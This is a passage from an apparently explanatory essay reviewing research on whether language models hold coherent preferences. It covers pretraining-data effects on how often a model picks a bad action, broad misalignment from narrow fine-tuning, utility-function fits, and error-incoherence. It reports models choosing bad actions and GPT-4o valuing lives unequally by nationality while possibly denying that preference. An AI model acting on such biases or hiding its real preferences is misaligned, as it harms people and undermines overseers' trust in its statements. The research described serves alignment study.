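The timing of the documents mattered less than Aristotle would have expected. After post-training, the model chose the bad action 13.2% of the time when the researchers had spread the documents throughout pretraining, and 15.2% of the time when they had instead added about a tenth as many at the very end of pretraining.

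But Tice and colleagues found that good early training didn't prevent the kind of broad change that Betley and colleagues had produced with narrow fine-tuning. They note other limits. Their models were far smaller than the leading ones, and they could afford to train each only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A model that picks the right answer in a two-option quiz might also behave differently over a long task with real tools.

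### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

Even if training gives a model preferences, they may not be as consistent as step 4 requires. Heylighen expects a model's preferences to be inconsistent, because it learned them from millions of people who disagreed. He thinks this inconsistency helps models adapt to different situations, and that no single utility function could describe their preferences.

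Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found more order than this suggests. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, which gave them the proportion of times that a model chose each outcome over another. To these proportions they fitted the formula

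P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome and σ² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next. Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and the other outcome has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits all of a model's choices, the more the model resembles an agent with a single ranking of outcomes.

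Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fit models' preferences better as the models became larger. Larger models' preferences were also more transitive. If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, its preferences would form a cycle, which a money pump could exploit, a quarter of the time. In the largest models, this happened less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, and their rankings of outcomes were more like each other's. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the rankings are similar because the models learned from much of the same text, as children in one town might learn from the same neighbours.

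Heylighen could answer that a choice between "A" and "B" allows for much less context than a real conversation. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting in a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the rankings still failed to predict many answers.

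Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that more capable models are often less coherent. They asked whether AI systems fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because their behaviour is erratic. To measure this, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

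Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". One of the tasks was to repair faulty software, and automatic tests checked the repairs. The table applies the paper's formula to a single test, scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0.

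| Passes in 10 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The model that passes eight times is by far the best of the three but also the most "incoherent", because its few failures don't follow a consistent pattern. So a high incoherence score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unreliable.

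Hägele and colleagues tested leading models of 2025 on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Task difficulty can't fully explain this, because long attempts were more incoherent than short attempts at the same task, even though they were about as successful. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent as the smaller models', though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of future AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

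The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a model chooses the parrot in 70 out of 100 repetitions. Mazeika and colleagues would record a preference for the parrot and ask whether it fits with the model's other preferences. Hägele and colleagues measure how much the answers to one question vary, which the first method largely averages out. They also measure errors against the answer the researchers wanted, so a model that pursued paperclips with perfect consistency would have an error-incoherence of zero.

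The coherence in step 4 requires having a consistent ranking of options and acting on it, so a model would need to do well on both measures. Ruth could rank all her options consistently and still act on that ranking only when she isn't tired. She would do well on the first measure but might do badly on the second. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at a task reduces the variance. But this can't remove bias, so if a model's average answer serves a bad goal, combining more of its answers will make it serve that goal more reliably.

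### How a model differs from a child

Developers control a model's training far more closely than any parent controls a child's upbringing. Tice and colleagues could remove nearly everything their model would have read about a subject and train four models that differed in little else. Nobody could do this with children, so researchers on upbringing rely on studies of twins, adoptions and mentoring programmes. But with only one model for each kind of training, the experiment resembles a study of four children from four homes. It is more convincing than such a study only because copies of a model with the same training probably differ less than children do.

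A language model also has less part in forming its own values than a person does. Ruth interpreted what her parents told her, and Anna looked for friends who borrowed as readily as she did. A model doesn't choose its training text, and Heylighen points out that the numbers inside it usually stay fixed once training ends. It can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation, but it won't live through decades of events, such as having children or losing a job, that could change its mind. Any lasting change in its preferences comes from developers retraining it. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. Their method is closer to what the dean's brainwashers did to Beth than to anything that happened to Ruth, although the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity for self-control, and it isn't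 clear that a language model has one.

The comparison is weakest on whether a stated value guides action. We can interpret what Ruth says and does using assumptions that work fairly well for other people, but it is much less clear that those assumptions apply to a model. Watson's test relies on calm and honest answers, but developers train models to sound calm and honest, whatever else the training does.

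Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between outcomes implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they report that it might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. We could take the denial as its considered value and the choices as a bias left by its training text, or take the choices as its real preference and the denial as a polite answer. The choices and the denial are all responses to hypothetical questions, so we can't tell from them how GPT-4o would act if it were dispatching ambulances.
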